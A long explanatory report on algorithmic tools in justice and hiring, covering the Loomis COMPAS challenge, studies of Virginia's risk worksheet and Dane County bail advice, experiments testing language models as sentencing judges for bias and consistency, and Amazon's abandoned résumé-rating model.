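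Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court invited the federal government's opinion. The U.S. Department of Justice, in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, advised the Court not to hear it, because the score had not affected the sentence and only one other state supreme court, Indiana's, had considered a similar question. The department accepted that a secret formula could have flaws that a defendant cannot effectively counter, and that other uses of a score might violate due process, such as helping to set a presumptive prison term. The Court denied the petition on June 26, 2017. A denial does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, and the Wisconsin State Public Defender, in *SCOTUS denies Loomis petition* (2017), wrote that the due process question would have to wait for another case.

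### Can a defendant dispute a secret formula?

The Wisconsin court's answer about accuracy covers only errors in the inputs. If a clerk enters the wrong number of arrests, a defendant who sees the questions and answers can point it out. But the software might also combine correct answers wrongly, give a factor too much weight or use an unsuitable comparison group. Defendants cannot find these errors without the formula. They also cannot show how much a clerical mistake matters, since correcting 12 arrests to 10 might lower the score by several deciles or leave it unchanged.

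Loomis may not have seen all the inputs either. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that the case record does not show whether the report contained all the information behind his scores. The department had not seen the report, which state law keeps sealed.

Its brief compared the secret formula to the confidential sentencing recommendations that federal judges may receive from probation officers. Appeals courts allow this confidentiality as long as the defendant can review the underlying facts. The comparison is imperfect because a judge who knows the facts can decide whether the officer's recommendation follows from them. With COMPAS, neither the judge nor the defendant can tell whether the score follows from the answers.

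### Trade secrets and simple public models

Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. The commercial argument for secrecy is that competitors could copy a published formula, which would give companies less reason to pay for the research behind one. Secrecy might also stop defendants from tailoring their interview answers to get a lower score, but this reason is weak for COMPAS because its risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which courts can check. The commercial reason is better, but it does not justify hiding the formula from the defence completely, because a court could let a defence expert examine it under a confidentiality order.

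Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the secrecy does not improve accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which she co-wrote, argues that criminal courts should avoid "black boxes", meaning complicated or proprietary formulas, because they raise serious constitutional concerns and nobody has shown them to be better than interpretable models. An interpretable model is a simple formula, perhaps a few rules or additions, that anyone can read, including its weights.

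Dressel and Farid's two-factor formula was about as accurate as COMPAS, which supports Rudin's argument. If such a simple formula does as well, a court gives up little accuracy by requiring a public one. Their finding comes from one county, though, and a more complex model might do better elsewhere or in predicting violence. It is reasonable to expect the vendor to prove any such advantage, since only the vendor has the secret formula to test.

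Many risk tools are already public. The Department of Justice's brief cites Ohio, Indiana and Missouri, where defendants can see which variables count and how much. Pennsylvania also publishes its scale. Secrecy therefore results from the choice of product and is not inherent in statistical prediction. A public formula can still be unfair, for example by relying on biased arrest records, but a defendant can identify the problem and challenge it.

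### Does a warning change anything?

The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), predicts that the warnings will not work. The warnings mention that studies have "raised questions" about racial disparities, but they do not name the studies or describe how serious the criticism is, so a judge cannot tell how much to discount a score of 8. The comment also cites anchoring, the tendency to base a judgment on available evidence even when it is weak. It suggests that courts exclude tools with secret methods or restrict their use until more studies exist.

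In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, who were asked to decide on bail in fifty past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed people's estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence in those estimates, but not their decisions to grant bail. Nor did the warnings help people identify the defendants who went on to reoffend. The results were essentially the same when the warnings were in plain language and added that the machine's accuracy was low.

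The participants were not judges and were deciding on bail, so the experiment does not settle how the warnings affect sentencing. A judge who sees the warnings in every report might learn to discount the scores, or might stop reading the warnings. But the Wisconsin court offered no evidence that warnings would lead judges to give scores the right weight, and this experiment suggests that people can take in a warning and still make the same decision.

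### Is "not determinative" a workable line?

Horne listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight", mainly because he later said the sentence would have been the same without it. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But Horne gave this assurance after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and neither he nor an appeals court could redo the decision without the score.

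The ruling's limits are also hard to reconcile. A judge may use a low score to help keep a prison-bound offender out of prison, but may not use a score to determine whether someone is incarcerated. If two defendants have similar records and only the one with the low score avoids prison, the other goes to prison because of a high score, even if the judge can list other reasons for the sentence.

Roggensack's distinction between considering a score and relying on it has the same problem. There is little point in considering a score unless it can change the decision, and a score that can do that will be decisive in some close cases. A more testable rule would require judges to record a provisional sentence before they see the score and to explain any later change.

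### Judges are opaque too

A defendant can inspect neither Northpointe's formula nor a judge's private reasoning. Manchanda and colleagues used 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, to try to infer the rules that judges follow. The magistrates chose between a personal bond, which allows release without payment, and cash bail. For each magistrate, the researchers generated all the simple decision trees that fitted the decisions about as well as the best one. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has a pending case.

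Between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's decisions did not fit any of the good trees. When the researchers read the records for a sample of these, they traced every one to a data error, charges outside the county or details missing from the database. After they set such cases aside, a small tree could reproduce at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because removing the cases that the trees got wrong raises their accuracy. Magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so predicting a refusal every time would have been right in most cases too.

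The differences between magistrates are more troubling. Two of them disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. In similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same outcome 76% of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. A defendant's chance of release can therefore depend heavily on who hears the case, and no magistrate publishes a formula that would reveal this.

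These findings weaken the case for unaided judgment, but they do not justify secret scores. COMPAS added an opaque formula to Horne's judgment instead of replacing it. His judgment was opaque too, but judges must state their reasons on the record, where an appeals court can review them. If the aim is to make judges more consistent, a published formula can provide a common standard just as well as a secret one.

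### Virginia's 2025 statute

Virginia has since addressed the issue by statute. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Cliff Hayes, said that AI tools often have "biases and lack of transparency", as quoted in WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The Code of Virginia (2025) requires a human decision-maker in every decision about detention, sentencing or parole. The law covers any algorithm that analyses data to produce recommendations or predictions, which is broad enough to include risk scores.

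The law does little for a defendant in Loomis's position. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services, the version that legislators first passed barred an AI recommendation from being the "sole basis" for a decision. The governor proposed amendments, and the final text does not contain that phrase. A judge who followed the score in every case would apparently still comply. The statute leaves AI recommendations open to "any challenge or objection permitted by law", but it does not give defendants a right to see the formula. They would have to base a claim to that right on something else, such as the due process argument that the US Supreme Court declined to hear.

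## How judges in Virginia used risk scores

Virginia judges were free to ignore risk scores long before the 2025 statute required that judges have the final say. In July 2002 the state began scoring people convicted of drug, larceny and fraud felonies to identify those who could safely stay out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that the scores changed the sentences judges gave but did not detectably reduce incarceration or improve public safety.

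### A worksheet for low-risk offenders

The tool grew out of a 1994 reform that abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. Virginia's sentencing commission built the tool by searching the records of 1,500 nonviolent offenders for facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years of a person's return to the community (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019, working paper).

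The score is based on the type of offence, any additional offences, age, gender, employment, marital status, recent arrests, and earlier convictions and incarceration. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier terms of incarceration add only nine. The commission set the cutoff so that the lowest-risk quarter of offenders fell below it, then raised it by three points in 2004. By 2016, 46% of the people scored were low risk, according to *Judging Risk*, a study of how Virginia judges use the tool.

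A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the worksheet after conviction. If the score is below the cutoff, a ticked box on the cover page marks the offender as "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". For someone facing prison, which in Virginia means more than 12 months, the alternative is probation or a shorter jail term. For someone facing jail, it is probation or another sentence without confinement. People with a violent conviction do not qualify. Judges must explain in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines. But for a low-risk offender the guidelines permit both the alternative and the usual range, so a judge can disregard the recommendation without giving a reason.

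The formula is public, as *Assessing Risk* notes, so defendants in Virginia do not face the secrecy that Loomis complained of.

### What the scores changed

Stevenson and Doleac matched the commission's records of felony sentences to court files to learn defendants' race and gender. They first compared people who scored just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups had similar ages, records and offences, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff was probably due to the ticked box. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In their *Online Appendix*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) put the difference at 1.75 months, against an average sentence of nearly 11 months.

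This comparison cannot show whether total incarceration fell, because judges may have favoured one group at the other's expense. To measure the total, the researchers used 64,675 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after the tool's introduction. They calculated how outcomes changed for defendants eligible for a score, then subtracted the change for defendants who were not. This removes the effect of anything that changed all felony sentencing at the time.

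After this adjustment, the chance of incarceration rose by 1 percentage point, sentences grew by about 4%, and new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by 0.8 points. None of these changes was statistically significant at the 5% level. When the researchers counted the three years from release instead, the rise in convictions was 1.6 points and statistically significant. Most of their other measures showed no clear change, so this is weak evidence that the tool increased crime, but there is no sign that it reduced crime.

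Judges also reacted when the box was blank, so it could affect individual sentences without reducing the total. Stevenson and Doleac used age, offence and record to estimate scores for people sentenced before the tool existed. After 2002, sentences fell by about 7% for the lowest-risk fifth of defendants and rose by about 10% for the highest-risk fifth. Legislators had intended the tool only to make sentences more lenient.

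Judges were more lenient than the legislature expected with a separate tool for sex offenders, which Virginia introduced in 2001. High scores permitted longer sentences, and low scores changed nothing in the guidelines, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protects judges from blame if the offender commits another crime. Several judges gave them this explanation, and it fits the result, but the study did not test it directly.

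### Why leniency to the young mattered

Researchers expected risk scores to reduce crime by helping judges jail the people most likely to reoffend. Because youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, this would have required judges to jail many more young people. Judges did this only partly. After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12%. But judges still diverted them 6 to 7 percentage points more often than older people with the same score and the same recommended sentence. This was true both below the cutoff, where judges diverted 44% of all defendants, and above it, where they diverted 16%.

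Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they see young people as less mature and less to blame, and expect many to grow out of crime. A judge who is lenient toward a 20-year-old with a high risk score may therefore be fully aware of the risk. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier simulations, including the one by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have counted some deliberate leniency as poor prediction and so overstated how much an algorithm could improve decisions.

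Their appendix estimates what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. If every low-risk offender had avoided jail and prison, the incarceration rate would have fallen by 19 percentage points. If low-risk offenders facing prison had each received a year in jail instead, it would have fallen by 7 points. The chance of incarceration for people under 23 would have risen by 8 to 16 points relative to older defendants, depending on the version of the simulation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that strict adherence would have led to slightly more reoffending. That estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in jail would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

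Judges' discretion therefore protected young defendants from much of the tool's severity, but it also prevented most of the reduction in incarceration that the legislature wanted. The tool's weak predictions also contributed to the disappointing results. Its AUC was 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing, compared with about 0.70 for COMPAS in Broward County. The gap is partly because Virginia scores only people convicted of similar nonviolent offences, who are harder to tell apart. A machine-learning model with many more inputs reached only 0.59, so a more complex formula would have added little.

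People just above the cutoff, who received harsher sentences, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing. This is evidence against another possibility, that incarceration itself made people reoffend later and cancelled out any gains.

### How use of the tool faded

The difference in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the tool's first two years. In most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. Stevenson and Doleac also found that the share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted gradually fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. *Judging Risk* reports 42% for 2016, which suggests a smaller decline.

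Judges may have paid more attention while the tool was new, or they may have tried it and learned little from it. A survey of Virginia judges found that only half "always" or "almost always" considered the score. One judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." *Judging Risk* reports that judges received almost no training in risk assessment and that its use varied widely between courts. Most judges agreed with considering the risk of reoffending, but most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Recommending treatment in the community is of little use where none is available.

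Pennsylvania had a similar experience with the sentencing tool it introduced in 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judges' resistance to it, and a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute draws on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials. Judges routinely ignored the recommendations and called them "useless" and "a waste of time". Some interviewees did not know that their courts were supposed to use the tool.

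### Racial gaps in the scores and the sentences

Race is not an input to Virginia's worksheet, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the gap in scores. The state later removed social factors such as employment and marital status from the worksheet. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed racial gaps in sentencing.

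They also found no evidence that the original tool had widened those gaps across the state. Judges already gave Black defendants harsher sentences before 2002, so a score that disadvantaged them did not necessarily widen the gaps. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. In the half of courts where the score appeared to influence judges most, the working paper found a relative increase of about 17%. This is a warning sign, but those judges may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

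A later study gives a more favourable account of the tool's effect on incarceration. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* summarises research led by Yi-Jen Ho on more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in Virginia. The tool's recommendation increased low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. But judges more often denied Black offenders alternatives to incarceration. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders and served about a month longer, roughly equal to the average reduction from the recommendation.

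Both studies find that a low-risk label leads to milder sentences, that judges often reject the tool's advice, and that Black defendants fare worse than white defendants with similar scores. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces incarceration and reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac detect no overall reduction in either from introducing the tool.

The two conclusions about incarceration concern different groups. Ho's figures cover people who received the recommendation. If judges compensated by punishing everyone else more harshly, as Stevenson and Doleac found, low-risk offenders could be incarcerated less while total incarceration stayed the same.

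Ho's evidence on reoffending is weaker. Among people the tool recommended for an alternative, about 14% reoffended if the judge agreed and nearly 26% if the judge chose incarceration. But judges could see facts the worksheet omits, such as a defendant's conduct in court. If they locked up the people who worried them most, that group would have reoffended more often whatever the sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison at the cutoff largely avoids this problem because the people on either side were so similar.

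The studies also differ on which defendants were affected by the racial gap in leniency. Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in how often judges diverted low-risk defendants, but above the cutoff, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants. Ho found a gap among low-risk defendants, which the earlier study may have been too small to detect. Neither finding shows that the recommendation caused the gap, since judges might have been just as unequal in their leniency without it.

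### Evidence from bail decisions

Dane County, Wisconsin, provided a stronger test by randomising which cases came with a score. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 bail hearings from the trial. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors covering age and criminal history to estimate the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime. A further formula turns the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit.

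The researchers calculated the recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only about half. The percentages below come from their published counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond recommended: judge chose it | 85% | 89% |
| Cash bail recommended: judge chose it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

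As in Virginia, the advice moved some decisions in each direction and left the total almost unchanged. The researchers also found no significant difference in error rates between decisions made with the advice and those made without it. They could not count every error, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But cases were assigned to the two groups at random, so on average both groups contained the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If fewer of these people received a signature bond in one group, more of them must have received cash bail there. The researchers could therefore compare the groups' error rates without knowing either group's total number of errors.

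In a 2019 working paper, Alex Albright studied how Kentucky judges responded to risk scores in bail decisions. According to Stevenson and Doleac's summary, racial disparities increased after the state adopted risk assessment, largely because some regions used the scores more than others. Uneven use can have this effect even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, if judges in a mostly white county follow advice to release more people while judges in a mostly Black county ignore it, release rates will rise mainly for white defendants.

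Bail differs from sentencing in ways that limit these comparisons. A bail judge's main task is to predict whether someone will return to court and stay out of trouble until trial, so a judge who predicts wrongly has failed at it. A sentencing judge must also consider blame and punishment, and may have good reason to be lenient with a high-risk offender. In Virginia, prosecutors also influence sentences through plea agreements, and they can see the score while they negotiate. An experiment with bail advice therefore can't show how a score would affect those negotiations, or whether a judge is right to depart from it at sentencing. Some habits may still carry over, and Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail too.

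Other research also suggests small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 studies that found modest reductions in incarceration and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

### Does a human in the loop correct a biased tool?

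Supporters of risk scores often answer concerns about bias by saying that a judge makes the final decision. The Virginia evidence supports part of this defence. Judges did not always follow the scores, and they softened the tool's heavy penalty for youth. In Dane County, the judge also imposed unnecessary cash bail less often than the tool alone would have.

Judges in Virginia do not appear to have corrected for any racial bias in the risk scores. The appendix compares defendants with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence before the same judge. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants, and women received sentences about 12% shorter than men. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants. The comparison also controls for a second risk estimate that includes race as a predictor, so a higher measured risk of reoffending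 does not explain the difference. Judges may have known relevant facts missing from the data, but if they were compensating for a score that disadvantaged Black defendants, one would expect those defendants to have received shorter sentences.

Judges also differ in how well they use their discretion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 bail judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which some judges who overrode an algorithm made better decisions than it did. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses were weak predictors of misconduct. A rule that only requires a human decision-maker, such as Virginia's 2025 statute, leaves both kinds of judge equally free to override the score.

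## Language models tested as sentencing judges

COMPAS and Virginia's worksheet estimate a risk and leave the judge to choose the sentence. A language model can output a specific prison term and written reasons for it. Researchers have given these models legal cases and compared their answers with those of human judges. The models' answers vary less than the judges' do, and some recent models apply clear legal rules without error. But the sentences they give can change with facts that should not matter. There is little public evidence that courts use them for sentencing.

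### From a risk score to a written sentence

A risk tool applies one formula to a few recorded facts, and researchers can check its scores against later arrests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that legal correctness is much harder to measure. If a language model proposes a four-year prison sentence, no later event will show whether that length was right.

A language model instead takes free text, in which the user describes the case and gives an instruction, called a prompt, such as to act as a judge and sentence the defendant. The model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next word from patterns in its training text. No fixed formula sets how many months an earlier conviction adds, so any detail in the description, including its wording, can affect the sentence.

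A model can also give different answers to the same text. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites a study in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models which side should win hypothetical legal disputes. Even with the temperature at zero, the lowest setting, some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions.

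Unlike COMPAS, a language model can give reasons, but these may not reflect what produced its answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess, as a legal scholar, whether a court was right to convict a man of aiding war crimes. Its answers depended partly on whether the case materials portrayed the man sympathetically, yet none of its explanations mentioned this. Sympathy also affected the decisions of human judges who decided the same case, and none of them mentioned it. With a model, however, a researcher can change one fact and rerun the case hundreds of times, which would be impractical with a human judge.

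### Is the average judge right?

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), Perry, Elyoseph and Solomon of the University of Haifa compared the sentences given by GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and every model was closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were.

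The researchers conclude that, with suitable prompts, models can sentence more accurately than judges. They accept that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argue that a model that comes closer than the judges do to the judges' average sentence is also closer to any plausible correct one. That does not follow. Suppose half the judges choose four years and half choose eight. The average is six, and each judge is two years from it. A model that always chooses seven is only one year from it. But if the correct sentence is four years, the model is wrong by three years and the judges by an average of two.

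If judges differ mostly for random reasons, their average is a better guide than any one judge's view, and a consistent model would make sentences depend less on which judge hears the case. But a program that printed the judges' average without using the case file would get a perfect score on this measure.

Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that most judges share. Virginia's judges, for example, gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score. A model that reproduced the average for each group exactly would have no error by the Haifa measure but would impose the longer sentence on every Black defendant. To find such a bias, researchers have to compare defendants who differ only in race.

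Another reason low variation is weak evidence of accuracy is that repeated runs of one model are likely to repeat its mistakes. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) put 25 questions about what is legally reasonable to people and to models. The models' answers clustered far more tightly, which the paper attributes to a lack of variability in the models. When 100 judges agree, each has considered the case separately, whereas 100 matching answers from one model all come from the same system.

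*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study also from Haifa, used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were about as severe. The study tested old models, since Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the data, *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv*, in October 2024. When a study uses real cases, the published judgments may also have been in a model's training text, so the model may be recalling the sentence instead of working it out.

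### Changing one fact at a time

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, tested for bias directly by taking 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changing one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, the judge's age, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The 65 characteristics they varied had 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions. They excluded some crimes for which a fact could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They tested 16 models, presenting each version separately so that a model could not compare them.

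Inconsistency is measured as the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the fact does. The paper gives two figures for the average at temperature zero, 15% and 18%. The measure counts any change, so some changes may be random variation rather than responses to the altered fact.

The study defines bias as a change in the sentence that tends to go in one direction, such as longer prison terms for men. Checking dozens of characteristics will turn up some apparent effects by chance, so the researchers tested whether each model showed more of them than chance would produce. Of the 15 models tested at temperature zero, 14 did. The direction often matched earlier findings about human courts. Where the defendant's sex mattered, women generally received shorter sentences, and defendants with a rural household registration, an official status in China, tended to receive longer ones. The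 test counts how many characteristics affect the sentence, so it shows that bias is widespread but does not measure how much it changes prison terms.

Court level was among the characteristics with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may learn to associate them with long sentences and propose a longer sentence even when the crime is the same.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models' sentences with those the courts had imposed, to test whether the errors were larger for some groups. They call this imbalanced inaccuracy, and a model can be biased without it. For example, if the courts sentenced both men and women to 150 months, and a model gave men 100 and women 200, the model would be biased against women but wrong by 50 months for both. In the experiment, 14 of the 15 models had significantly unequal errors.

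On average the models missed the real sentence by about 65 months, or 219% of its length. A sentence that is too short can't miss by more than 100%, so the 219% reflects sentences that were much too long. Short real sentences inflate the percentage, since proposing 24 months when the court imposed six months is a 300% error. Even so, an average miss of more than five years is hard to reconcile with the Haifa pilot, in which the models were about as severe as the courts. The choice of models may explain part of the difference, because Hu and colleagues mostly used small and mid-sized models that do not work through a problem step by step before answering. But the DeepSeek reasoning model in their sample was not significantly fairer, and neither were the newer or larger models.

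They also found that models whose sentences were closer to the courts' tended to be more biased, which is another reason not to treat agreement with judges as proof of fairness. They attribute this to models learning the courts' biases along with their sentencing patterns. Differences in how easily bias can be detected may also contribute, since random variation can hide a bias, and models with less consistent answers showed fewer biases.

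### Victims, prestige and the choice of model

In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026), a researcher at a New Jersey high school, tested five models for two biases that psychologists have found in people. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments. Liu ran each version of a case until a model had given 10 valid answers or made 30 attempts.

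In one scenario, a student lends an iPad to a classmate, who breaks it in one version. The models rated the lender's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken, while people in an earlier study rated it 0.5 points higher. In a sexual assault scenario, people rate the victim about 0.9 points lower if she first consented to intimacy and then withdrew her consent. Liu reports that no model did this, but only the two versions of ChatGPT answered both forms of the question, and they gave the highest possible rating of 9 each time, so the test could easily miss a difference.

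The sentencing test concerned an employee who stole from patients. Only the defendant's job changed.

| Average prison sentence | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years |

Claude Sonnet 4 gave no valid answer. In the human study that Liu used for comparison, the defendant with the more prestigious job received a sentence about eight months longer. Only DeepSeek clearly showed this effect, and with ten runs per version, the small differences in the other models may be due to chance. The choice of model affected the sentence more than the defendant's job did. Gemini gave the same receptionist nearly two years more than DeepSeek did, so a court that adopted one of these models would also be choosing how severely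 to sentence, perhaps without knowing it.

The halo effect was stronger when the defendant was a company accused of discrimination. The models awarded employees roughly 1.6 to 3 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. In a death penalty case, an expert witness's university made little difference on average, but ratings of the likelihood of a death sentence ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10.

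### Precedent and sympathy

*Judge AI* repeats an experiment in which Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The appeal concerned guilt, not the sentence. The judges had to decide whether a military chief who supported an army that committed atrocities could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that favoured overturning it. The judges also read about a defendant who either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

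The judges were significantly more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man, and precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. Posner and Saran ran the case 100 times on GPT-4o, which upheld 49 of 50 convictions when precedent supported them and about three quarters when precedent opposed them. Whether the defendant was sympathetic made no significant difference. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured conviction. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so about 40% of the time. Telling GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges, and should influence it too, did not produce a sympathy effect.

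GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the published article repeats the test on newer models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed precedent but also favoured the sympathetic defendant. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed precedent at a temperature setting of 1.0 but tended to go against it at 0.7. A court clerk could change this setting without knowing that it affected whether the model followed precedent.

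The later study, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a civil dispute about which state's law applies to a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro was also right every time, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout chose correctly only 50% of the time. Neither study tested a model released in 2026.

Posner and Saran doubt that this makes models better judges. GPT-4o decided the war crimes case much as law students had in a follow-up experiment, and few people would say that students judge better than professionals. But students could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact, which weakens the argument. A stronger reason for caution is that sentencing rarely has one correct answer. The law usually gives judges a range, and a model that ignored remorse or efforts to make amends would miss facts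 that can lawfully justify a shorter term.

### What courts use language models for

The best evidence on US courts is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a random-sample survey of federal judges. About 22% of the judges use AI tools at least weekly, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). The most common uses are legal research (30%) and reviewing documents (15.5%). One in three judges permits or encourages staff to use AI, and 20% formally prohibit it. The survey report, quoted in Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, concludes that AI is "not yet a routine, embedded part of most judges' decision-making processes".

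The best-known example from a federal judge also concerns research. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), an insurance dispute involving the meaning of "landscaping", appeals judge Kevin Newsom suggested that judges could use ChatGPT to help find the ordinary meaning of words (Kieffaber, 2026).

There is much less evidence of language models deciding sentences. *Judge AI* says that nobody has used them as judges, although judges and arbitrators already use them for legal analysis. The federal survey does not cover state courts, which sentence most American defendants, or courts in other countries. A judge could also ask a chatbot to suggest a sentence without recording it or mentioning it in the published reasons. It is therefore unclear how often, if ever, this happens.

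A language model used only for research and drafting can still affect a sentence. Posner and Saran had GPT-4o summarise the long trial judgment and the precedent before it decided the appeal, and they warn that summaries can omit important details. If a model's summary of a defendant's file leaves out evidence of remorse, a judge who relies on it may impose a longer sentence.

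## Amazon's résumé model and scored video interviews

Employers ran into the problem of software that copies past human decisions years before anyone tested language models as judges. Amazon's experimental résumé model, which the company abandoned by early 2017, and the video-interview scores that journalists tested in 2021 both predate the use of language models to screen applicants. Scoring interviews with AI has continued, and Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded answers.

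### Amazon's experiment

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. Dastin (2018) reported this for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relying on five anonymous sources who knew the project. One of them said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

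The team built 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and trained them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. Those résumés covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were biased against women. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants share, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

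Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other discriminatory ways to sort people. Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, only partly because of bias. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results, and executives lost hope in the project.

Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates" but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The anonymous sources said recruiters did so when searching for new hires but never relied on the recommendations alone. Both accounts could be true, depending on what "evaluate" means. Dastin gives no figures for the size of the penalty, so the case is good evidence that a model can learn such a bias, but it doesn't show that any particular woman lost a job because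 of it.

### How a model learns the penalty

A model can learn to score women lower even when its data doesn't list applicants' sex. Suppose a company has 1,000 old résumés from equally qualified people, 800 men and 200 women. Its managers hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Developers remove names and sex from the files and train a model to predict whom the managers hired. The word "women's" appears on 50 of the women's résumés and none of the men's. "Executed" appears on 40% of the men's résumés and 10% of the women's. Neither word influenced the managers.

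| | Résumés | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Without "women's" | 950 | 175 | 18% |
| With "executed" | 340 | 66 | 19% |
| Without "executed" | 660 | 114 | 17% |

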